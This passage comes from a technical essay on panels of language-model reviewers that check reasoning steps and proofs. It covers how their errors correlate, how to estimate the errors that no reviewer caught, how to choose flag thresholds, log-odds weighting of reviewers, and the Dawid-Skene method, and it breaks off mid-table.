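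The gap between the real and simulated panels could also come from either dependence between judges or some items being harder than others. Kohli attributes only 7% of the gap to item difficulty, but the simulation measures difficulty by how much people disagreed. An item can be easy for people but hard for language models, and the simulation would count the resulting errors as dependence between judges.

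The number of items needed depends on the error rate. Kohli's estimate settled after 200 to 300 items, but each judge was wrong on about a third of them. A reviewer that misses one wrong step in ten would need to check roughly 700 to 1,000 wrong steps to make as many errors.

### Other tasks and reasoning steps

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar number on a different task. It tested seven models with three prompts each, and asked each of the 21 configurations whether the text of a product listing supported a claim such as "the colour is silver". Across 12,726 products, the mean error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between configurations that used the same model and 0.34 between those that used different models. Panels of three different models with one prompt each were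 right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for panels of one model with three prompts.

This panel did better than its best member, scoring about 95% against 92.1%, even though its effective number of votes was close to Kohli's. An organiser therefore can't use the effective number of votes to choose between a panel and its best reviewer. The comparison somewhat favours the panel, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label without review for the 89% of products where the panel agreed with it. Any error that the label and the panel shared would therefore count as a correct verdict. They found no mistakes in an audit of 100 unanimous verdicts, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%.

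The errors of more recent models may overlap less. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested whether models could tell if a long research report or coding session met a single requirement. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the coding sessions.

Those figures are further from independence than they look. On the reports, the three models were wrong about 7% of the time. If two such models erred independently, both would be wrong on only about 4% of the items that at least one got wrong. An overlap of 16% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2, about half of Kohli's figure. Nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 3.5 independent votes.

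None of these studies tested a panel on reasoning steps. The data for such a test exist, since Pandit and colleagues ran 29 models on the same 1,860 labelled steps. Other work suggests that shared errors are common in mathematics too. In one case from *QEDBENCH* (2026), solvers who had to prove a false statement invented algebraic facts, and nearly every leading AI judge gave the resulting "proofs" 0.9 out of 1.

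*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested repeated votes by a single model on step-by-step mathematics. When a model consistently applies a wrong rule, a majority vote makes the wrong verdict more stable. On altered solutions, voting cut GPT-OSS 20B's score on one question from 76.3% to 32.0%. Shared errors alone can't explain a drop that large. If single verdicts are right 76% of the time on average, a majority vote should be right at least 53% of the time however the errors are distributed, so something else probably differed between the two runs.

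### Knight and Leveson's programs

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The method works well if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption by running 27 programs, written independently at two universities, on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

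The programmers made the same mistakes without copying one another. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, trace these failures to developers interpreting ambiguous specifications the same way, using the same design strategies and reasoning similarly. Reviewers of reasoning steps face the same risks if the instruction is ambiguous or they all check a step in the most obvious way.

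Nogueira and colleagues repeated the experiment with programs written by twelve language models for 224 problems. If one program fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and another fails *F*₂, we would expect them to share *F*₁ × *F*₂ / *T* failures if they fail independently. For example, two programs that fail 20 and 30 of 200 tests would be expected to share 3 failures. The programs in the experiment shared many more failures than the formula predicts.

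As a result, a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability only from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt. Reading the code also showed that programs that failed on different tests often had the same fault, so a low overlap in failures doesn't prove that the causes are different.

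### What separation can and cannot remove

Reviewers can influence one another only if they see one another's work, so an organiser should hide the other verdicts, the majority so far and the name of the author. Scarinci and colleagues had a second expert relabel 400 of their products on a screen that hid the first expert's label, the panel's vote and the original decision. The two experts agreed on 395 products, and because of the blinding, copying cannot explain that agreement. But they worked in the same field and used the same list of product attributes, so they could still have shared assumptions.

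Hiding the author's identity matters most when a model may be reviewing its own work. Han cites a test in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, although they caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. Removing the author's name may not be enough, because a model may still favour text written in its own style.

A model reviewing work in a new session can't see the conversation that produced it, but it may still find the same errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude reviewed them about equally well in the original session and in a new one. On average, 60% of the errors found by either review were found by both. Two Claude reviews in separate new sessions overlapped by 52%, while a new-session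 review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 overlapped by 46%.

One review each by Claude and GPT-5.4 found 85 of the planted errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. But some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, since the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4.

Reviewers that work separately can still make the same mistakes because of what they learned in training. Developers train models on overlapping text and often on the output of other models, so a false belief can spread across companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. More accurate models were also more likely to do this, even when they came from different developers. Replacing weak reviewers with strong ones may therefore reduce the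 number of errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

Two reviewers with nothing else in common would still tend to miss the same steps if some steps were harder for both of them. Suppose half of the wrong steps are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 50%. Each reviewer then misses 30% of wrong steps overall, so if their misses were unrelated, 9% of wrong steps would get past both. In fact 13% do, a correlation of 0.19, even though the reviewers' misses are independent within each half. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a theory of such coincident errors in software in 1985.

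Kuai and colleagues try to separate question difficulty from other causes of shared failures. For each pair of models, they measure a question's difficulty by how many of the other models fail it. They then estimate how often each model in the pair would fail at that difficulty, and count the shared failures beyond what those rates predict. They give more weight to shared failures on easy questions, because two competent models should rarely fail those together by chance. Among 18 models from six families, they found significant dependence that difficulty didn't explain. However, if all 18 models had learned the same falsehood, the questions it affected would look hard, so this method may understate dependence, whereas Kohli's may overstate it.

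The remedy for shared errors depends on their cause, although the effective number of votes does not. If reviewers share a false belief, the organiser needs a reviewer with other evidence, such as a source checker or a program. If a type of error is hard to notice, a more specific instruction may be enough. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that missing premises were the hardest flaw for both people and models to spot. With a general prompt, models detected 31% of them. A prompt that listed the types of error raised this to 79%, with the same false-alarm rate of 20%. A prompt aimed only at missing premises raised detection to 90%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 50%.

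*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) used a collection of prompts with different strategies to help small models find most of the errors in a set of proofs. With those prompts, the models also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. An organiser who tries this should recalculate both correlations, because specialised prompts might make reviewers' misses less alike but give them new false alarms in common.

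### Estimating how many errors everyone missed

Two reviewers' results can also give a rough estimate of how many errors neither found. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a long argument and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10 errors, or 60%. If the first reviewer finds 60% of all errors, its 12 errors are 60% of the total, so there are 20. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, which leaves 4 that neither found.

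In general,

estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The method applies Nogueira and colleagues' formula for shared failures in reverse. Their formula predicts the overlap from a known number of tests, whereas the organiser here uses the known overlap to estimate the total.

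The estimate assumes that the reviewers' detections are independent. If both tend to find the same obvious errors, the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too low. We can measure how far too low with Song's planted errors, because the true total is known. In one pair of reviews, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors in total, including 17 that neither reviewer found. There were actually 150, including 65 that neither found. The correlation between their misses was only about 0.31, lower than the average in Kohli's panel.

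When reviewers are similar, the estimate of total errors is therefore best read as a minimum. When they are specialists, it can be too high. A reviewer who checks calculations and one who checks sources may find none of the same errors, and the formula then divides by zero, even if together they have found every error.

The estimate is also unstable when reviewers share few errors. If the two reviewers in the first example had shared 5 errors, the estimate would have been 24 errors in total, with 7 unseen. With 7 shared errors, it would have been about 17 in total, with 2 unseen. The organiser should confirm each error before counting it, because a false alarm by one reviewer raises the estimate.

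Planting known errors gives a useful check. Suppose an organiser adds 50 and the two reviewers together find 35, or 70%. If they find real errors at the same rate, the 16 they found are 70% of about 23, leaving about 7 unseen instead of 4. This estimate doesn't assume that the reviewers are independent, but it does assume that the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

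## Choosing how many objections reject a step

Reviewers often disagree about a step, so before the review starts, the organiser needs a rule for turning their verdicts into a decision. The simplest rule rejects the step if at least *m* of the *n* reviewers flag it. With three reviewers, *m* = 1 is the any-flag rule, *m* = 2 is a majority vote, and *m* = 3 requires all three to flag the step. Lowering *m* catches more wrong steps but also rejects more correct ones. The best setting depends on how common errors are, how harmful each kind of mistake is, and whether the reviewers look for the same errors.

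### Detection and false alarms under each rule

Suppose every reviewer has the same detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F*, and their errors are conditionally independent. The panel then rejects a wrong step with probability

panel detection rate = sum, for *j* from *m* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) × *D*ʲ × (1 − *D*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Here *j* is the number of reviewers who flag the step, and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* reviewers from *n*. Replacing *D* with *F* gives the panel's false-alarm rate. The panel's detection rate simplifies to 1 − (1 − *D*)ⁿ under the any-flag rule and *D*ⁿ under the unanimous rule.

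The table applies the formula to three reviewers who each detect 60% of wrong steps and flag 5% of correct ones. The last two columns assume 1,000 steps, of which 100 are wrong.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong steps missed | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 60% | 5% | 40 | 45 |
| Any flag (*m* = 1) | 93.6% | 14.3% | 6 | 128 |
| Majority (*m* = 2) | 64.8% | 0.7% | 35 | 7 |
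| Unanimous flags (*m* = 3) | 21.6% | 0.01% | 78 | 0 |

The majority vote removes most of the false alarms but catches few extra errors. To detect 95% of wrong steps, it would need about 65 of these reviewers, while the any-flag rule would need four. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a bound that explains why a majority vote needs so many. When *D* is above one half, a majority misses a wrong step with probability at most exp(−2*n*(*D* − ½)²), which shrinks slowly as *n* grows if *D* is only a little above one half.

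Larger panels also allow thresholds between a single flag and a majority. With nine such reviewers, the any-flag rule would reject 37% of correct steps, and a majority vote would detect only 73% of wrong ones. Requiring three flags would detect 97.5% of wrong steps and reject 0.8% of correct ones.

### From flags to a decision

The number of flags also indicates how likely a step is to be wrong. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that the step is wrong divided by the probability that it is correct. Before the review, the odds are *b* / (1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate. Each flag multiplies them by *D* / *F*, and each pass multiplies them by (1 − *D*) / (1 − *F*). Aksu proves the same rule for accepted answers, where each independent check that an answer passes multiplies its odds of being correct by a fixed ratio.

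For the reviewers in the table, a flag multiplies the odds of an error by 12 and a pass multiplies them by 0.42. If 10% of steps are wrong, the odds start at 1 to 9. After one flag and two passes, the odds are 1/9 × 12 × 0.42 × 0.42, or about 0.24, which is a 19% probability that the step is wrong.

| Base rate | No flags | One flag | Two flags | Three flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of steps wrong | 0.1% | 2% | 38% | 95% |
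| 10% of steps wrong | 0.8% | 19% | 87% | 99.5% |
| 40% of steps wrong | 5% | 59% | 98% | 99.9% |

Costs decide how high the probability must be before the organiser rejects the step. Rejecting a correct step wastes the cost of a false alarm, and passing a wrong step incurs the cost of a miss. Rejection is cheaper on average when

probability of error > false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

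Suppose a false alarm wastes 10 minutes of someone's time and a missed error takes 100 minutes to put right later. The organiser should then reject any step with more than a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of being wrong. If 10% of steps are wrong, one flag is enough to pass that threshold. If the two mistakes took equal time, the threshold would be 50%, and the organiser would need two flags. One flag becomes enough when a missed error takes about 4.2 times as much time as a false alarm.

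The share of steps that are wrong can matter as much as how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong step is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the same three reviewers should need three flags to reject a step when 1% of steps are wrong, two when 10% are, and one when 40% are. An organiser who sets the number of flags using difficult Olympiad proofs and then keeps it for routine calculations, where fewer steps are wrong, will therefore reject too many steps.

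These probabilities assume that the reviewers err independently. If all three always gave the same verdict, three flags would provide no more evidence than one, and at a 10% base rate the chance of an error would be 57% instead of 99.5%. After three passes, the chance of an error would be 4.5% instead of 0.8%.

A false alarm can also be the more expensive mistake. When an AI system attempts open research problems, valid solutions are rare, and throwing one away may lose a discovery. For this situation, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, set a limit on the false-alarm rate and then look for the highest detection rate within it. Experts read everything that passes, so the number of solutions they read for each valid one is

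1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *D*) / (*p*(1 − *F*))

where *p* is the share of solutions that are valid, and *D* and *F* apply to whole solutions. If one solution in 20 is valid and *F* is 5%, a detection rate of 38% means reading about 13 solutions for each valid one. A detection rate of 70% cuts that to about seven. This approach suits organisers who can't put a price on a miss but know how many valid solutions they can afford to lose.

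### Specialists

The formulas above also assume that every reviewer can catch every error. Suppose instead that a panel has a calculator, a source checker and a critic who looks only at logic. Each catches 90% of the errors in its own field and flags 5% of the errors in the other two. Rejecting a wrong step by majority takes two flags, and the second will usually have to come from a reviewer who can't see the problem.

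The panel's detection rates are then:

- any flag: 1 − 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 91%;
- majority: 0.9 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 9%;
- unanimous flags: 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.2%.

An organiser who looked only at average performance would not expect this result. If the three types of error are equally common, each specialist detects a third of all errors. With that rate, the binomial formula predicts 70% detection under the any-flag rule and 26% under a majority rule. The first figure is too low and the second too high because the specialists miss different errors.

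If each specialist also flags 5% of correct steps, the any-flag rule rejects 14.3% of them. Most of these false alarms are avoidable, because a specialist that flags errors outside its field no more often than correct steps adds only noise there. If the organiser sends each step only to the relevant specialist, detection stays at 90% and false alarms fall to 5%. Allowing a "cannot judge" verdict has much the same effect, if specialists use it. A step that contains both a quotation from a source and a calculation needs a specialist in each.

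When a panel has several reviewers in one field, the organiser can set a threshold for each field and reject the step if any field reaches its threshold. For example, a step might be rejected if two of three critics object to the logic, or if the calculator raises a single flag. This works even when all flags within a field have equal weight.

### Pessimistic verification

Huang and colleagues tested the any-flag rule with repeated checks by a single language model, a method they call pessimistic verification. They reasoned that models seldom find a subtle error on a single reading, but usually have a sound reason when they object. Acting on a single objection should therefore catch more errors with a modest increase in false alarms. They compared three ways of arranging the checks.

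**Simple.** The model reads the whole proof several times in parallel, with the same prompt each time. One objection rejects the proof.

In the **vertical** variant, a program cuts the proof into chunks with a set maximum number of lines. The model checks each chunk once, with the problem and the full proof in view, and an error in any chunk rejects the proof. The model reads every line closely only once, but it spends as much effort on obvious errors as on subtle ones.

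In **progressive** checking, the model first reads the whole proof. If it finds no error, it checks each half, then each quarter, and stops after any round that finds an error. Three rounds require at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks. Chunks have a minimum size, so a short proof may need fewer checks. With a minimum of six lines, a 24-line proof would go through one check of 24 lines, two of 12 and four of six.

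In all three variants, the prompt instructs the model to accept proofs with small, easily fixed mistakes and to reject only for critical errors. This matters a great deal under the any-flag rule, because otherwise a single overly strict review would reject a sound proof.

Huang and colleagues first compared simple pessimistic verification, the any-flag rule, with majority voting on 300 solutions to Olympiad-level problems. The any-flag rule's score improved steadily with more readings, while the majority vote's score hardly changed. They left majority voting out of their later experiments.

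They then tested the progressive variant on the full set of 1,000 solutions, which human experts had graded. Only solutions with full marks counted as correct. The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini. The detection rate for a single reading can be calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| Method | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 91.7% | about 66% | 76.8 |
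| Progressive, up to three rounds | 85.0% | 81.6% | 83.3 |

The progressive method raised detection by about 15 percentage points and false alarms by 6.7. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, that tradeoff is worthwhile only when more than about 30% of proofs are flawed. If 10% are flawed, it is worthwhile only when a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. The true tradeoff is probably better, because many of the "correct" proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected had critical errors that the graders had missed.

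Weaker models gained more from the method but also rejected more correct proofs. Qwen3-30B-A3B's balanced F1 rose from 52 with one reading to 79 with the progressive method, but its objections to proofs that the graders had accepted were mostly nonsense. An organiser should therefore check a weak model's false-alarm rate before rejecting steps on a single objection.

The progressive method does best on cost. The table compares it with 12 identical readings. The token counts express input tokens as the number of output tokens that would cost the same.

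| Model and method | Balanced F1 | Tokens per proof | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one reading | 78 | 2,976 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini, 12 readings, any flag | 87 | 35,676 | $0.071 |
| GPT-5-mini, progressive | 85 | 7,147 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one reading | 52 | 3,089 | $0.001 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 12 readings, any flag | 77 | 40,667 | $0.018 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, progressive | 79 | 11,680 | $0.005 |

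The progressive method scored slightly below 12 full readings for GPT-5-mini, at a fifth of the price, and slightly above them for Qwen, at less than a third of the price. Part of the saving comes from stopping early on proofs with obvious errors.

Huang and colleagues also used the reviewers to help a model solve problems. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote a proof, the reviewers looked for errors, and the model revised the proof until it passed or the model ran out of attempts. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model scored 13 of 42 points without review, 17 with 12 simple readings, and 22 with four progressive rounds. The progressive run used about 985,000 tokens, compared with 1.31 million for the simple one and 129,000 without review.

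Most of the improvement came from two problems, and the score on a third fell from 6 to 4 with either kind of review. Each method had only one graded result, so chance could account for some of the difference. On another set of 12 hard problems, review also improved accuracy, but the model sometimes spoiled a correct solution while revising it. In a system like this, a false alarm can therefore create an error as well as waste time.

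### Why repeated checks find less than the formula predicts

The any-flag formula overestimates how many errors one model will find over repeated readings. The readings aren't independent across errors, because the model finds some errors easily and others hardly at all. For a model that detects 50% of errors in one reading, the formula gives 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, for three independent readings.

Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each easy error but only a 10% chance of catching each hard one. Its average detection rate is still 50%. In three tries, it would catch 99.9% of the easy errors but only 27.1% of the hard ones, or 63.5% overall. It would need 14 tries to reach 87.5%, the rate it would reach in three if every error had a 50% chance of being caught.

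The same example could explain why the majority-vote curve is flat. A majority of three finds 97.2% of the easy errors and 2.8% of the hard ones, for an average of 50%. With more tries, the first figure approaches 100% and the second approaches zero, so the average stays at 50%.

Real models caught fewer flawed solutions than the formula predicts in Nie and colleagues' tests. On the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify, a single reading by GPT-5-mini rejected 66.3% of flawed solutions. If its readings had been independent, 16 of them would have caught practically every flawed solution, but the any-flag rule caught 82.9%. Extra readings can also stop helping under other thresholds. With the threshold set to keep false alarms to at most 5%, gpt-oss-120B's detection rate on a set of Putnam competition problems went from 41.4% with 16 readings to 39.7% with 64. On research-level proofs, the rate stayed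 at 35.6%.

Repeated runs seem to find fewer additional errors in harder material. When Barkallah and colleagues applied the any-flag rule to GPT-5.5's direct readings of research proofs, the share of errors found hardly rose above the 54% from a single reading. When they checked the rewritten proofs module by module, adding runs raised the share from 66% to 71%. Eight runs by a smaller model still missed about 40% of the known errors in their collection of flawed mathematics papers.

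Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) met the same problem with a majority vote in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. GPT-5 accepted seven of 48 flawed proofs of two hard Olympiad problems, and taking a majority over five readings didn't fix this. A considerably weaker model had written the proofs, so a strong reviewer can repeatedly miss the same flaws even in a weaker author's work.

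False alarms can be just as stable. Nie and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B read 100 official solutions to Putnam problems 16 times each, and at least two correct solutions were flagged all 16 times. No threshold on the number of flags could have accepted these solutions without also accepting every flawed one.

After a few repeats, changing what the reviewer sees, as the progressive method does, usually helps more than asking again. A simple test is to run a model 16 times on labelled steps and record how many additional errors each run finds. It makes sense to stop repeating once the gain from another run is smaller than the harm from its additional false alarms.

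### When one flag is too few

The any-flag rule works only if individual reviewers seldom object to correct work. Nie and colleagues compared three rules over 16 readings, allowing each to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. The table shows the share of flawed solutions each rule rejected. "Over the limit" means the rule rejected more than 5% of valid solutions.

| Model and material | Any flag | All 16 flags | Best threshold |
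|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, Putnam | Over the limit | 19.7% | 38.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B, Hard2Verify | Nearly always over | 33.3% | 69.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B, research proofs | Over the limit | 29.8% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, Putnam | Over the limit | 34.6% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, Hard2Verify | 82.9% | 50.9% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, research proofs | Over the limit | 32.3% | 42.6% |

On Hard2Verify, none of the GPT-5-mini readings used by the any-flag rule rejected a valid solution, so there was no reason to require a second flag. On the other two sets, the same model and rule exceeded the limit. The any-flag rule can therefore be the best choice for one kind of material and unusable for another, even with the same reviewer.

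The sets had only 35 to 50 valid solutions each, so a limit of 5% allowed one or two false alarms. Nie and colleagues also chose the best threshold on the same solutions they used to test it, so the results in the last column are too favorable.

Language models that are reluctant to object need a low threshold, though not always the lowest. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most judges accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of invalid feedback. Requiring only four objections raised this to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback.

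Those results are much closer together than they would be if the judges were independent. If each of 14 independent judges had a detection rate of 25%, requiring four objections would catch 48% of invalid feedback, while requiring a majority would catch less than 4%. Changing the threshold has less effect when judges tend to catch the same errors, and it would have no effect if all 14 always agreed.

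Reviewers' instructions also work like a threshold. Mahdavi and colleagues took a majority vote over five readings by a Qwen model and changed only the prompt. With a general prompt, the vote accepted 99.9% of correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt written for proofs, it accepted 87.1% of correct proofs, and 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct. An organiser who rewrites the instructions therefore has to reset the threshold.

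### Setting the threshold on labelled steps

The binomial formula is useful for planning, but an organiser with labelled steps can do without its assumptions. The panel judges every labelled step, and the organiser counts the flags on each. For every possible *m*, the share of wrong steps with at least *m* flags is the panel's actual detection rate, *D*ₘ, and the share of correct steps with at least *m* flags is its actual false-alarm rate, *F*ₘ. These counts already include the effects of shared mistakes, unequal skill and specialisation. The best threshold is the one with the lowest

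cost per step = *b* × (1 − *D*ₘ) × miss cost + (1 − *b*) × *F*ₘ × false-alarm cost

The base rate *b* should come from the material that the panel will review, since labelled collections often have far higher error rates. For the three reviewers in the first table, with 10% of steps wrong and a miss counted as ten false alarms, the expected loss per step is equivalent to 0.19 false alarms under the any-flag rule and 0.36 under a majority vote. If a miss and a false alarm count equally, the loss is 0.13 under the any-flag rule and 0.04 under a majority vote.

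An organiser with a fixed limit on false alarms can set the threshold using only correct steps, but a small sample needs a safety margin. Nie and colleagues show that, to be 90% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 5%, the organiser should choose a threshold that rejects at most one of 100 labelled correct solutions. For a limit of 10%, it can reject at most five. The same numbers apply to steps if they are randomly sampled and independent of one another, but steps from the same solution may not be independent.

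When Nie and colleagues set thresholds this way for gpt-oss-120B and then tested them on other Putnam problems, simple voting did poorly. For the 5% limit, even requiring all 16 flags wasn't strict enough, so the rule rejected nothing. For the 10% limit, the rule required 15 flags and rejected one of 50 valid solutions but only 17 of 58 flawed ones. Confirming each objection before acting on it worked much better on the same problems, rejecting 47 of the 58 flawed solutions at the 10% limit.

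The rule also has to deal with missing verdicts. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, 9.7% of the judges' outputs were unusable, mostly because of formatting. Requiring ten of 14 judges to approve an item is the same as rejecting it after five objections when every verdict is usable, but the first rule treats a missing verdict as an objection and the second treats it as approval. Jain and colleagues found that missing verdicts hardly affected rules based on counting objections but badly affected a majority vote. This favours the any-flag rule, but a step with no usable verdicts would also have no flags. An organiser should therefore set a minimum number of usable verdicts, including at least one from the relevant specialist, before a step can pass.

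The number of flags is also worth keeping after the decision. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* found that a panel of seven models judging code was much less reliable when the vote was close. The panel wrongly rejected 33.7% of correct programs in close votes, compared with 7.5% in other votes, and wrongly accepted 53.6% of incorrect programs, compared with 39.1%. An adjudicator's time is therefore better spent on steps that barely reach or barely miss the threshold than on steps with a clear count.

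## Weighting reviewers by their reliability

Counting flags gives every reviewer equal weight, although a flag from a careful reviewer is better evidence than one from a reviewer who flags half of all steps. An organiser who has some steps with known verdicts can use them to calculate how much weight each flag should get. Several methods estimate reliability without known verdicts, from the pattern of agreement between reviewers, but their estimates can be badly wrong when reviewers make the same mistakes.

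### Log-odds weights

The rule for updating the odds of an error after each verdict also works for unequal reviewers, if each verdict uses that reviewer's own rates. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so that, if errors are conditionally independent,

- a flag adds ln(*D* / *F*) to the log-odds of an error;
- a pass adds ln((1 − *D*) / (1 − *F*)), which is negative for any reviewer better than chance.

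The table gives these weights for three very different reviewers. The first two have the rates that Pandit and colleagues measured on Olympiad steps, and the third is invented.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | A flag adds | A pass adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 5.7% | 2.63 | −1.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.1% | 1.6% | 1.84 | −0.09 |
| Strict critic | 95% | 40% | 0.86 | −2.48 |

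Llama-3.3-70B seldom flags a step, so its flag is strong evidence of an error, but its pass is almost no evidence that the step is correct. The strict critic flags so many correct steps that its flag is weak evidence of an error, but it misses so few errors that its pass is good evidence that the step is correct. A single weight per reviewer can't represent this difference in reliability between a reviewer's flags and its passes.

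Suppose 10% of steps are wrong, so the log-odds start at ln(0.1 / 0.9), or −2.20. If GPT-5 and the strict critic flag a step and Llama passes it, the total is −2.20 + 2.63 + 0.86 − 0.09 = 1.20. The odds are then e^1.20, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a 77% probability of error. Other pairs of flags give very different results:

| Who flags the step | Who passes it | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
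| GPT-5 and the strict critic | Llama-3.3-70B | 77% |
| GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B | Strict critic | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B and the strict critic | GPT-5 | 27% |

A majority vote would reject all three steps. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the weighted rule rejects only the first. Otherwise, it rejects a step when the total exceeds ln(harm of a false alarm / harm of a miss).

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 how best to weight independent voters choosing between two equally likely options, and Bernard Grofman, Guillermo Owen and Scott Feld included the result in their 1983 survey of theorems on group judgement. If each voter is equally accurate whichever option is correct, a voter who is right with probability *p* should get the weight ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). No other way of combining the votes is right more often. A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight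 of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker voters to outvote the stronger one. In the earlier panel of one 90% voter and two 60% voters, where a plain majority did worse than the strong voter alone, the weighted vote follows the strong voter.

### Estimating the weights from labelled steps

A reviewer's detection rate often depends on the type of error. In the earlier panel of a calculator, a source checker and a logic critic, each reviewer caught 90% of errors in its own field but only a third of errors overall, and flagged 5% of correct steps. Suppose the calculator flags a step and the other two pass it. This pattern occurs for 27.4% of wrong steps and 4.5% of correct ones, so it should multiply the odds of an error by 6.1. Weights based on the overall rates multiply the odds by only 3.3. If 10% of steps are wrong, the probability of an error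 is 40%, but the overall rates give 27%.

Using the overall rates gives the wrong result because it treats the two passes as evidence against an arithmetic error, which neither of those reviewers could have seen. If the organiser knows that a step contains only a calculation, the simplest remedy is to use rates measured on calculations. If the type is unknown, the organiser can calculate the probability of the verdicts given each type of error, then average these probabilities, weighting each by how common that type is.

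Another problem is that small samples can produce extreme weights. Suppose a new reviewer flags 8 of 10 wrong steps and none of 20 correct ones. Its estimated false-alarm rate is zero, so its flag has an infinite weight and would override the whole panel. Shrinkage prevents this by pulling each estimate towards a typical value. For example, the organiser can add ten imaginary wrong steps and ten imaginary correct ones, and assume the reviewer performs on them like the panel's average member. If that member detects 60% of errors and flags 5% of correct steps, the new reviewer's detection rate becomes (8 + 6) / 20, or 70%, and its false-alarm rate becomes (0 + 0.5) / 30, or 1.7%. Its flag now has a weight of 3.7. As real labels accumulate, the imaginary steps affect the estimates less.

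Shrinkage makes the estimates usable but not precise. The false-alarm rate is usually harder to estimate than the detection rate, because good reviewers raise few false alarms. For a reviewer with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 60 wrong steps and 300 correct ones would give the weight of a flag to within roughly half a unit (a 95% interval), which changes the odds by a factor of 1.6.

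An organiser needs to calibrate numerical scores before combining them, because a 0.8 from one process reward model may correspond to a different risk of error than a 0.8 from another. The organiser can sort labelled steps into bands by score and record how many in each band are wrong. If 30 of the 100 steps that a model scored between 0.7 and 0.8 are wrong, the organiser can treat a new score in that band as a 30% probability of error. This figure holds only for material with a similar base rate of errors.

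Averaging calibrated probabilities is cautious. Suppose the base rate of error is 10% and two reviewers each report an 80% probability of error. The average is 80%, which is correct if both rely on the same evidence. If their evidence is conditionally independent, adding both reviewers' changes in log-odds to the base rate's log-odds gives 99.3%. Most pairs of reviewers fall somewhere between these cases, so an organiser who doesn't know how far the reviewers' errors overlap should start with the average.

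### Dawid and Skene's method

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate reviewers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They wanted to recover patients' true responses from the answers that different people had recorded. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls their model a workhorse for crowdsourcing, where many people label the same items. The method has four stages:

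1. Guess the probability that each step is wrong.
2. Treat the guesses as if they were labels, and calculate each reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each step is wrong.
4. Repeat the second and third stages until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose reviewers A, B and C judge 20 steps. A simple first guess is the share of reviewers who flag the step.

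| Who flags | Steps | First guess | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
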